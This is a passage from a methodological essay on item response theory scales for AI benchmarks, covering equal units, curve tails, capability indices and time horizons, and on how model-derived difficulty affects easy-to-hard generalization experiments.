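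The two sides mainly disagree about what "linear" describes. Wherever the fitted curve holds, a ten-point gain on the index multiplies the odds form of a benchmark score (the share of marks gained divided by the share lost) by the same factor from any starting point. The factor is about 1.5 on WinoGrande and 5.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 4. Epoch AI's statement is true in this sense because of how the index works. The claim that equal gains are equally impressive is separate, and the evidence for it is poor. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later advance less noticeable, or that the data on early models were too sparse.

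### Odds on these items and capability in general

Even if a set of items fit the Rasch model perfectly, the scale's units would be equal only in the log-odds of success on those items, and equal gains in log-odds can differ in practical value. Lewis compares an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, with a system for making scientific discoveries, which could be valuable even if it seldom succeeds. A gain of one logit raises a success rate of 99% to 99.6%, which might still be far too low for an autopilot. The same gain raises a success rate of 0.1% to 0.27%, which cuts the average number of attempts per discovery from 1,000 to about 370.

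The measured gain also depends on the choice of items. A developer could improve a system by two logits on competition mathematics and half a logit on software engineering, and IRT has no rule for determining how much general capability the system has gained. Michell quotes Embretson, a psychometrician who defends IRT, as conceding that latent attributes have "no natural metric".

Lewis accepts that people can sometimes put gaps in order even when they can't measure them, which still gives more information than a ranking alone. For example, the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, people might agree that one advance in AI was much larger than another without agreeing on how many times larger.

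Claims about difficulty are better supported if they are limited to odds of success. If a Rasch scale puts one problem two logits above another, any solver's odds of success should be 7.4 times lower on the harder problem. Researchers can test this on a new AI system that sometimes solves both. The scale offers no comparable test of whether solving the harder problem takes twice as large an advance in general capability.

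## Whether the units stay equal where almost nothing is solved

Even a claim about odds of success relies on the logistic curve, and for the hardest items it relies on the curve's tail, where success rates are far below 1%. Suppose a solver's success rate is 50% on one item, 1% on a second and 0.01% on a third. On a logistic curve, the second and third items are about as far apart in difficulty as the first and second. Other curves give the two steps different relative sizes. The table compares five curves, each scaled so that the step from 50% to 25% is 1.1 units, as it is in logits.

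| Curve | Step from 50% to 1% | Step from 1% to 0.01% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 35 | 3,460 | 99 |
| Logistic | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Normal | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Five steps, all of which must succeed | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The normal and Cauchy curves are the cumulative distribution functions of the normal and Cauchy distributions. The five-step curve gives the chance that a solver gets five independent steps right, where the chance of success on each step follows a logistic curve.

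Ordinary data can rule out the Cauchy curve, which predicts 11% success on an item three logits above the solver, while the logistic curve predicts 5%. The logistic and normal curves are much harder to distinguish, because as scaled here they never differ by more than 1.5 percentage points. But for an item 9.2 logits above the solver, the logistic curve gives a success rate of one in 10,000 and the normal curve one in 130 million. Conversely, a measured rate of one in 10,000 puts the item 9.2 units above the solver on the logistic curve but only 6.1 on the normal curve.

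Lewis notes that the logistic curve replaced the normal one in chess ratings because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. A player rated 800 points below an opponent should score about 0.2% on Elo's original normal curve and 1% on the logistic curve. Chess has enough recorded games to reveal such a difference, but AI benchmarks have very little data in the tail.

Ho and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and a cut-off straight line to their benchmark scores. R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line, while AIC and BIC each favoured the logistic curve by 18 points. That margin would be clear if errors were equally large at every score, but a prediction near 0% can't be much too high. Where the logistic curve predicts 1%, the line predicts zero, and that gap of one percentage point is negligible compared with the typical error on held-out scores, which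 is about ten points. The similar fits therefore provide almost no evidence about which curve is right in the tail.

### How many attempts would settle it

Testing the shape of the curve takes more than one item, but it can be done by having the same two solvers attempt an easier and a harder one. Suppose a strong solver succeeds on the easier item 50% of the time and a weak solver 25% of the time. Each curve then predicts the weak solver's success rate on the harder item from the strong solver's rate on that item. The last column shows roughly how many attempts each solver needs on each item for an 80% chance of distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal one at the 5% significance level.

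| Strong solver on the harder item | Weak solver, Cauchy | Weak solver, logistic | Weak solver, normal | Attempts per solver and item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.34% | 0.13% | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0033% | 0.0006% | 200,000 |

Making 5,000 attempts is affordable for short questions but not for long tasks. At AutoformBench's limit of $200 a run, the attempts on the harder item in the second row could cost $2 million.

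These numbers also assume that the two items have equal discrimination. A 0.13% success rate for the weak solver in the second row would fit either a normal curve or a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1.8 on the harder item, and results from two solvers can't show which is right. An analyst who fits the 2PL to data from a normal curve would therefore tend to conclude that rarely solved items are unusually steep.

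The cancellation conditions use only the order of success rates, but researchers must establish that order first. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 attempts at each, for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300, and telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. A single check of double cancellation needs three such comparisons. If every system fails every item, all the observed success rates are tied at zero, and the data pass the check whether or not the conditions hold.

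### Tests on real examinations

Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a method that Karabatsos had published in 2001 for testing the cancellation conditions. The method estimates success rates while forcing them to obey the conditions, which lets an analyst check whether the observed rates are compatible with the conditions. In simulations, it distinguished data that met the conditions from data that did not. An existing test scale that had seemed to satisfy the conditions under the 2001 method failed under the improved one. Domingue (2014), in an article with the same title, applied the approach to a case chosen to be favourable, a reading test that its designers had built to support equal intervals.

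Fitting the Rasch model to data that do not follow it need not do much practical harm. When Domingue did this with some data, the estimates bunched together at low abilities, but the resulting distortions were small in simulations of how people use test scores to judge schools and educational programmes. Those uses mostly involve pupils whom the test can measure, so the simulations are weak evidence about items that almost nobody solves.

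Perline and colleagues could not calculate how many violations chance alone would produce in their data. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* simulates data in which any violations come from chance, and compares the observed violation rate with the simulated rates. With 250 respondents the procedure often missed real violations, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. Karabatsos (2017) tested the whole series of cancellation conditions together, rather than double cancellation alone.

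Samples of 1,000 attempts per item are feasible in schools and for AI questions that are cheap to run. That is enough for an ordinary test, but an item with a success rate of 0.1% would yield only one success on average, so the sample would provide almost no information about how the hardest items rank by success rate.

### Lopsided curves

The logistic, normal and Cauchy curves are symmetric, so a solver's success rate approaches 0% in the same way as it approaches 100%. Items that require several steps can have lopsided curves. The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima's logistic positive exponent model allows for this by raising the 2PL curve to a power ξ:

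P(success) = [1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))]^ξ

With ξ = 1, this is the 2PL. When ξ is a whole number, it can represent the number of independent steps that must all succeed. The table uses an item with ξ = 5, a = 1 and b = 0.

| Ability θ | Chance of success | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14% | −6.6 | |
| 0 | 3.1% | −3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 21% | −1.3 | 2.1 |
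| 2 | 53% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Ability rises by one unit in every row, but progress measured by the log-odds on this item would appear to slow to just over a third of its initial rate.

Bolt and colleagues simulated test answers with two- and three-parameter versions of Samejima's model, which generally fitted real test data better than the 2PL and the three-parameter logistic model did. Standard models applied to the simulated answers produced an artificial slowdown in growth. The simulation shows that this error is possible, because Bolt and colleagues knew the true growth, which nobody knows for real pupils or AI systems.

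Bolt and Liao (2022) explain in *Item Complexity* that the error is easy to miss because the ability scale can stretch to absorb much of the lopsidedness, leaving little visible misfit. They argue that multi-step complexity is a likely cause of the slowdown in subjects such as mathematics. Curves that lean the other way, probably because of guessing, could explain why harder items on verbal tests tend to show DIF favouring one group. In their analyses, that pattern disappeared easily once the model allowed lopsided curves. An apparent AI advantage on the hardest items could therefore come partly from a wrongly shaped curve.

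### When newer tests discriminate more sharply

AI benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones in Lewis's comparison, or about twice as steep if the fit omits the penalty on large values. *Increasing Item Complexity* (Yen, 1985) describes a similar pattern in school tests. As the tests get harder, the average slope, or discrimination, often rises, and the spread of abilities and difficulties shrinks. Yen suspected that harder items combine more skills, and a formula based on that idea predicted the shrinkage in several sets of simulated data.

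Rising discrimination could be mistaken for faster progress. If a fit gave every benchmark the same slope, steady progress would appear to become 1.5 times as fast when steeper benchmarks replaced the older ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating each slope separately. But it can compare an old benchmark's slope with a new one's only through models that link the two, and those models may nearly saturate the old benchmark and solve almost none of the new one. The comparison then depends on the upper tail of the old benchmark's curve and the lower tail of the new one's.

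Suppose models A, B and C score 50%, 97% and 98.5% on an old benchmark, while B, C and D score 2%, 4% and 50% on a new one. Only B and C have scores on both, so the gap between them sets the new benchmark's slope relative to the old one's. The table gives the gains in the old benchmark's units.

| Curve for both benchmarks | Gain from A to B | Gain from C to D | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
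| Logistic | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Normal | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Five-step | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

If the models were released at equal intervals, the symmetric curves would show progress slightly slower at the end than at the start, and the five-step curve would show it 50% faster at the end. Sampling error can matter just as much. If the new benchmark had 100 questions and B had solved three instead of two, the ratio on the logistic curve would be 2.2. The real index draws on many more models and benchmarks, which averages out some of the sampling error but doesn't correct a mistake in the shape of the curve.

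The newer benchmarks also test different skills. Lewis points out that they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the newer models are especially strong. Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, studied the same problem in a reading test taken by more than 75,000 young children. Children name letters in the easiest items and fill in missing words in the hardest. Liao and colleagues fitted a single ability with the 2PL, then measured how much it reflected letter skills and word decoding. From the lower half of the scale to the upper half, the weight on letter skills fell from 0.44 to 0.16 and the weight on word decoding rose from 0.72 to 0.92. A unit at the bottom of the scale therefore measures a different mix of the two skills from a unit at the top.

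Liao and colleagues also quote Carlson, who argued in 2017 that such scales can be reasonable measures of growth if teaching shifts from one skill to the next. Similarly, a scale that increasingly measures reasoning may be appropriate if reasoning matters more at higher levels of AI capability. But a change in the rate of progress could then reflect the change in what the scale measures.

METR's time horizons may have a similar break between short and long tasks. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis finds that progress speeds up at around the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. Counting Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowered its time horizon by about 25%. Lewis attributes this to success falling more sharply with length among the longer tasks. A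 single curve fitted to both groups is too shallow for the longer tasks, and removing the short failures makes it steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. If so, the index and the time horizons could share a distortion, and the acceleration that both show in 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The difference in slopes may also be an artifact of the data. Most results come from recent models, so benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for those models have many scores near 100% or 0%, and the fit may underestimate their slopes. Lewis expects the acceleration to survive a change of curve, and to weaken only slightly if the fit uses only benchmarks older than the models tested on them. In a related check, Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier results. The estimated acceleration fell from 1.95-fold to about 1.7-fold, and the average rate of progress fell from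 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

### What survives a change of scale

Rankings are the most robust result. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) introduces a method that estimates a language model's ability from both its accuracy and the length of its reasoning. In a simulation where the method assumed the wrong link function, it still ranked abilities more accurately than a standard logistic fit with the right one, partly because reasoning length gave it extra information. The simulated difficulties were also concentrated near the middle of the scale, where the common curves agree, so the simulation did not test the tail.

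Some conclusions survive any order-preserving change of scale, provided that the order itself is right, and others do not.

| Question | Does order alone determine the answer? |
|---|---|
| Which of two systems is more able? | Yes |
| When did a system first pass an earlier system's level? | Yes |
| Which item has the median difficulty in a set of odd size? | Yes |
| Is progress steady, speeding up or slowing down? | No |
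| How many times larger is one gap than another? | No |
| When will a trend line reach a level no system has reached? | No |
| Which of two sets of items is harder on average? | Only in some cases |

Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, warns that without equal units, conclusions about average achievement and the relative gains of different groups depend on arbitrary scaling decisions. Average difficulty has the same problem. For example, one set might have items at difficulties 0 and 3, and another might have two items at 2. The second set is harder on average, 2 against 1.5, but after exponentiating every difficulty, the first is harder, 10.5 against 7.4. If each item in one set is harder than the item of the same rank in the other, that set stays harder on average under any rescaling that preserves the order of difficulties.

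Some changes of scale are more plausible than others. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in, for example, the index raised to the 250th power. Analysts can therefore try a few reasonable curves and keep the comparisons that hold on all of them. In the example with four models, the gain from A to B is at least four times the gain from B to C on all three curves, but whether the gain from C to D exceeds the gain from A to B depends on the curve.

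## Using model-derived difficulty in easy-to-hard experiments

In experiments on easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model on easy items and test it on hard ones. This mainly requires ranking the items by difficulty, so it avoids most of the problems with units. Because researchers have to grade the test, they use hard items with known answers as stand-ins for problems that people can't check.

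The standard design compares three copies of one model on the same hard items: one trained on easy items, one trained on hard items, and one left untrained. If training on easy items helps nearly as much as training on hard ones, the skill has carried over. The result depends on which items the researchers call hard. For example, a third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Kordi and colleagues found that this question was in the hardest tenth of its benchmark for language models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

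### The 2024 experiments

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure came from how badly four small language models predicted the answers. In the main experiment, they gave Llama-2-70B eight or ten solved examples, either easy or hard, and then tested it on hard questions. They summarised each result as

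supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

where E, H and U are the accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and with no examples. If the three accuracies were 57%, 58% and 50%, easy examples would have recovered 7/8 of the gap, or 88%.

Across four sets of questions, the share recovered was between 70% and 100%, but some of these estimates are very uncertain. The figure for going from high-school to college science was 97%, give or take 59 percentage points, partly because there was little gap to recover. On high-school and college questions together, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. The estimate for grade-school science is much firmer, at 96%, give or take 10 points. The share recovered was lower for larger jumps in difficulty, falling from 74% to 57% on college questions when the examples came from third grade instead of eighth grade.

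Examples might help only by showing the model the format of the test. To check this, Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format didn't fully explain the benefit. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and caution that the results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, which people can't label reliably however hard they try.

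In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the difficulty levels that come with MATH, a collection of competition problems, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Because judging a solution is often easier than producing one, they trained reward models on the easy problems and used them to score attempts at the hard ones. Weighting a vote among many attempts by these scores worked better than a plain majority vote, especially on hard problems.

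They also used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model further, which raised its accuracy on the whole test from 28.8% to 34.0%. An earlier model trained on all levels had scored 33.0%. But nearly all of the gain came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of only three problems out of 262. The voting results are therefore better evidence of easy-to-hard generalization than the accuracy on the whole test.

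In Easy2Hard-Bench, Ding and colleagues calculated difficulties from human results for competition mathematics, programming and chess puzzles, and from the results of thousands of language models for three other sets. They divided each of three of the six sets into seven bins by difficulty, trained a separate copy of a model on each bin, and trained one more copy on a random mixture of the same size. The copies trained on single bins did best, relative to the copy trained on the mixture, when their training and test items were similar in difficulty. This pattern doesn't require a model-derived scale, since it appeared with human difficulties on competition mathematics and chess as well as with model-derived difficulties on school mathematics. The comparison with the mixture can't show whether any of the training was better than none.

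### Ten bins and thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues took results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks, fitted a Rasch difficulty to every question, and sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They then took seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and reported the change in accuracy from the same model before fine-tuning.

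The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes becoming losses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, training on any bin had little effect on performance in the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gains carried over to other bins moderately well for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models.

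Part of the fading comes from measuring gains in percentage points. If training adds half a logit to a model's ability on every question, its accuracy rises from 50% to 62% in a bin of medium difficulty, but only from 5% to 8% in a very hard one. This effect can make a gain look smaller, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. A fairer comparison keeps the test bin fixed and varies the training bin, and the largest gains still come from training on bins close to the test bin.

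Small training sets are a more serious limitation. A bin of ARC has 117 questions, and a bin of MuSR, a set of long reasoning stories, has about 76. Kordi and colleagues left two other benchmarks out of the main results because their bins had fewer than 55 questions and the models showed no meaningful sign of learning from them. Small bins could also explain the weak results on ARC.

The rank correlations between the fitted difficulties and human measures, though mostly weak, vary a lot from benchmark to benchmark.

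| Benchmark | Human measure | Correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The leaderboard included only level 5 problems from MATH, so even the easiest of the ten bins would count as hard in the 2024 experiment with reward models.

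Ding and colleagues had found much better agreement between model-derived difficulty and human judgments. When volunteers judged which of two problems was harder, the model-derived order matched the majority's choice 94% of the time on GSM8K, 74% on ARC and 73% on a set of common-sense questions, where chance would give 50%. Kordi and colleagues say that Ding and colleagues selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgments, which would raise these figures.

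The choice of statistical model matters too. When Kordi and colleagues tried the four-parameter model, it put questions that no AI model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a success ceiling of zero was enough to explain the failures. An experimenter who used that fit to select the hardest questions for a generalization test would have left these out.

### Why the results seem to conflict

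Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the optimistic results of 2024, and attribute the difference partly to human measures that fail to separate problems that are easy for models from those that are hard for them. But the experiments also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared each with no training. If a model scored 50% untrained, 52% after hard training and 51.8% after easy training, the first comparison would show that easy training recovered 90% of the gain from hard training, and the second would show that it added only 1.8 points.

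The starting models also differed. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so a few examples could bring out a lot of unused ability. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to answer questions, which had less unused ability to bring out.

The training method may matter even more. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models were trained on problems whose graphs have at most 14 nodes and edges in total, then tested on larger ones. Every method improved results on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, worked best. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may reflect that method more than the easy data.

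*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also found that easy data worked better for reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH scored 29.0% on level 4, while the same model trained on all levels scored 24.9%. Training on a random sample of the same size from all levels did even worse, so the smaller training set does not explain the advantage. Such a small model probably solved the hard problems too rarely to learn from them.

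Other recent work supports mixing difficulties. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learns from a stronger teacher's feedback on its answers. Students trained only on extremely easy or extremely hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a diverse mixture. Together, the experiments suggest that easy training data can help on harder items, but that the benefit usually shrinks as the difficulty gap widens and depends heavily on the starting model and the training method.

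### When related models decide what is hard

If a model's own failures define the hard set, its score on that set is weak evidence of how well it solves hard problems in general. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) includes an experiment in which a model learns from its own answers, and its accuracy determines which items count as easy or hard. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but using it to choose test items would favour those that exploit the model's particular weaknesses. Training might then fix one weakness, such as misreading a certain format, and appear to have taught the model to solve harder problems.

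Relatives of the tested model can cause the same problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models, one at a time, to remove easy items from four test sets. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. The remaining items were harder for every model, not just the one used as the filter. But they were much harder for models built from the same base model as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter.

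The loss-based measure in the 2024 experiment by Hase and colleagues has a mild version of this problem. One of the four small models used to compute it was Llama-1-7B, a predecessor of the Llama-2-70B they tested. In the ten-bin experiment, the thousands of leaderboard models probably include many derivatives of the models that Kordi and colleagues trained.

Kordi and colleagues checked their bins on two Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, which is good evidence that the order applies to newer models. But Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5, so this check does not show whether the order applies to a model family left out of the fit. It also does not test the results of training on the bins.

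In another check, they refitted the difficulties using a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the models. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.998 or higher. But random removal leaves related models in the data, so removing every Qwen and Llama derivative would be a more demanding test.

### Items that are hard only by chance

Suppose 100 items are equally difficult, and every model has a 30% chance of solving each one. A researcher has five models attempt each item once and labels an item "hard" if all five fail. The chance of five failures is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so about 17 items get the label. A new model then attempts those 17 items and solves 30% of them, or about five.

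The five original models would also solve 30% of the "hard" items if they tried again, so training played no part in the new model's 30% score. But if the new model had trained only on easy items, its score would look like impressive generalization, because the earlier models scored zero on the same set. This is an example of regression to the mean. Items selected for extreme results are selected partly for luck, which doesn't carry over to the next attempt.

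Suppose the researcher adds 100 items that every model has only a 1% chance of solving. All five models fail on about 95 of them, so the hard set has about 112 items. An untrained new model solves 5.4% of the set on average, and 84% of its successes are on the 17 items that were never especially hard. A small gain on a hard set can come entirely from these easier items.

More sorting attempts reduce the problem, but it takes a lot of them if many items have low success rates. The table shows the share of items that would be labeled "hard" because every attempt failed.

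| Chance of success per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | almost none |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Models also solved most of the seemingly unsolved Leipzig research questions after repeated attempts, without any training.

Bins based on fitted difficulties can also regress. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the estimates have random errors of 1 logit, the share of the variation that is real is

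1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 69%

If true difficulties and estimation errors both follow bell curves, items with an estimated difficulty four logits above average are really about 2.8 logits above average. According to the estimates, a model whose ability is two logits above the average difficulty should solve 12% of these items, but it will actually solve about a third. A prior of the right width corrects for this on average by pulling the estimates towards the middle, but one that is too wide corrects too little.

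Chance adds little error to the difficulty estimates in the ten-bin experiment because they draw on results from 4,354 models. If 5% of the models solve a question and their results are independent, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.07 logits. But in experiments at the frontier, a researcher who sorts items by one attempt from each of seven or nine leading systems should expect some items to rank among the "hardest" only by chance.

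### When success changes the definition

"Hard" can also mean only that current models fail. If a researcher defines the hardest bin as the items that no model has solved, every model included in the results scores zero on that bin by definition, however capable it is, so none can ever be shown to generalize to the hardest items. For example, suppose a newly trained model solves 20 of the bin's 100 items. When the researcher adds the model to the results and sorts again, those 20 items leave the bin, and the model's score on it drops from 20% to zero.

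With thousands of models, one more result hardly changes a fitted difficulty, but it still shifts as the whole population improves. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in model capabilities could alter the difficulties and the patterns they found. Researchers can avoid arguments about whether a solved item was ever hard by fixing the list of hard items before training. They can then describe those items by population and date, such as "items that these nine systems failed in September 2026".

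### Faulty items in the hardest bin

Items with wrong answer keys are concentrated among the hardest items, and they can distort an easy-to-hard experiment. They hide real progress when used for testing, because a model that learns to answer them correctly still gets no credit. Training on them teaches a model wrong answers, which makes hard data look less useful than it is and easy data look better by comparison.

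Hase and colleagues simulated the effect of label errors on training by corrupting labels, making hard questions twice as likely as easy ones to have a wrong label. On high-school and college science, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. An experiment that doesn't check the labels on its hard questions could therefore favour easy training data even if correctly labelled hard data would have been better.

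Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest bin and too few to explain its difficulty. Phang and colleagues found that filtering out easy items left a larger share of items on which human annotators disagreed. Such disagreement makes success on these items harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

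### Which remedies work for unsolved items

Each remedy addresses only some of these problems, and some remedies are much less useful when no system has solved the hardest items.

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | If no system has solved the hardest items |
|---|---|---|
| Sort with model families unrelated to the tested model | Shared blind spots | More families' failures strengthen the lower bound on difficulty but can't rank the items |
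| Use separate runs for sorting and testing | Chance failures | Still works, but fresh runs may miss very low success rates |
| Freeze the difficulties before training | Success changing the definition | Still works for a dated list of unsolved items |
| Test an untrained copy under the same conditions | Mistaking chance or extra attempts for learning | Still works |
| Use a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on solvers | Shared blind spots, chance failures and changing definitions | Still works, and can rank the items |
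| Check the answers independently | Faulty items | Still works if someone can establish that a solution exists |

Holding out a model family is not enough by itself. In the example with 100 equally difficult items, a new model from an unrelated family would still solve 30% of the supposedly hard ones. Giving an untrained copy of that model fresh attempts at the same items would show that training did not cause the 30% success rate.

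The untrained copy needs the same tools, token limit and number of attempts as the trained one. Other controls can then show which aspect of the training caused any difference between the two copies. The mixture of difficulties in Easy2Hard-Bench tests whether the difficulty of the training items matters, and the trivial examples from Hase and colleagues test whether learning the format is enough.

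The untrained copy is especially useful for unsolved items. Suppose no system has solved any of 100 items, and the trained and untrained copies each make ten fresh attempts at every item. The trained copy solves six items and the untrained copy solves none. If training made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to be solved by either copy, so the chance that the trained copy would solve all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. This is fairly strong evidence that training helped, and it requires no estimate of the items' difficulty. But if the six items were variations on one problem, they would count as little more than a single success.

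The comparison can't show how far the skill has carried over, because the six items may have been barely out of reach. Measuring how far requires a scale of difficulty that still applies when every system fails, such as the size of a graph or the number of deductions in a logic puzzle. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on deductive reasoning tasks generally fell as this kind of difficulty increased. A researcher could train on small instances, test on sizes that no system had solved, and record the largest size at which the trained copy succeeds. No human needs to be able to solve these instances, as long as a program can check the solutions.

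Built-in measures work only within one type of problem, and they can miss what makes problems hard for models. The correlation of −0.08 between reasoning steps and difficulty in MATH shows that a plausible measure can fail badly. It makes sense to check that a measure predicts success on smaller items before trusting it on unsolved ones.

Even with a good measure of difficulty, the hard items may also not be representative of problems that people can't check. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too favourable. They trained one easy-to-hard method to recognise true statements using simple comparisons of numbers, then applied it to harder material. They tested this and other methods on items with distracting features, with training sets that had very few examples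 of one answer, and on mathematics mixed with political opinions that had no correct answer. None did reliably well. A set of unsolved items could include questions with no definite answer, and a model that answers them confidently has not generalized usefully.

### When model-derived difficulty is legitimate

Model-derived difficulty is the right measure when difficulty for models is part of the research question. For example, a developer may want to know whether training on items that current models usually solve also improves results on items they rarely solve. It is also the right measure when weak models stand in for human supervisors. Hase and colleagues used their loss-based measure this way, to see how well a stronger model handled questions that were hard for small models.

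A difficulty scale based on one group of models also makes predictions that can be wrong, because its definition doesn't guarantee that items hard for that group will be hard for unrelated models in fresh runs. If they are, the scale has passed a real test. The Qwen3 results are evidence of this kind for the ten bins. Unsolved items can't pass such a test until some system solves them.

Model-derived difficulty is less suitable for deciding which problems people can supervise. The question about the rolling ball belongs in the hardest bin for models, but almost any adult could label it correctly. People had supplied answers for all ten bins, so weak generalization from the easiest bin to the hardest doesn't show that human supervision fails there. An experiment on human oversight should choose its training items by whether people can label them reliably. It can then use model-derived difficulty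 to describe how hard the test items are for AI systems.
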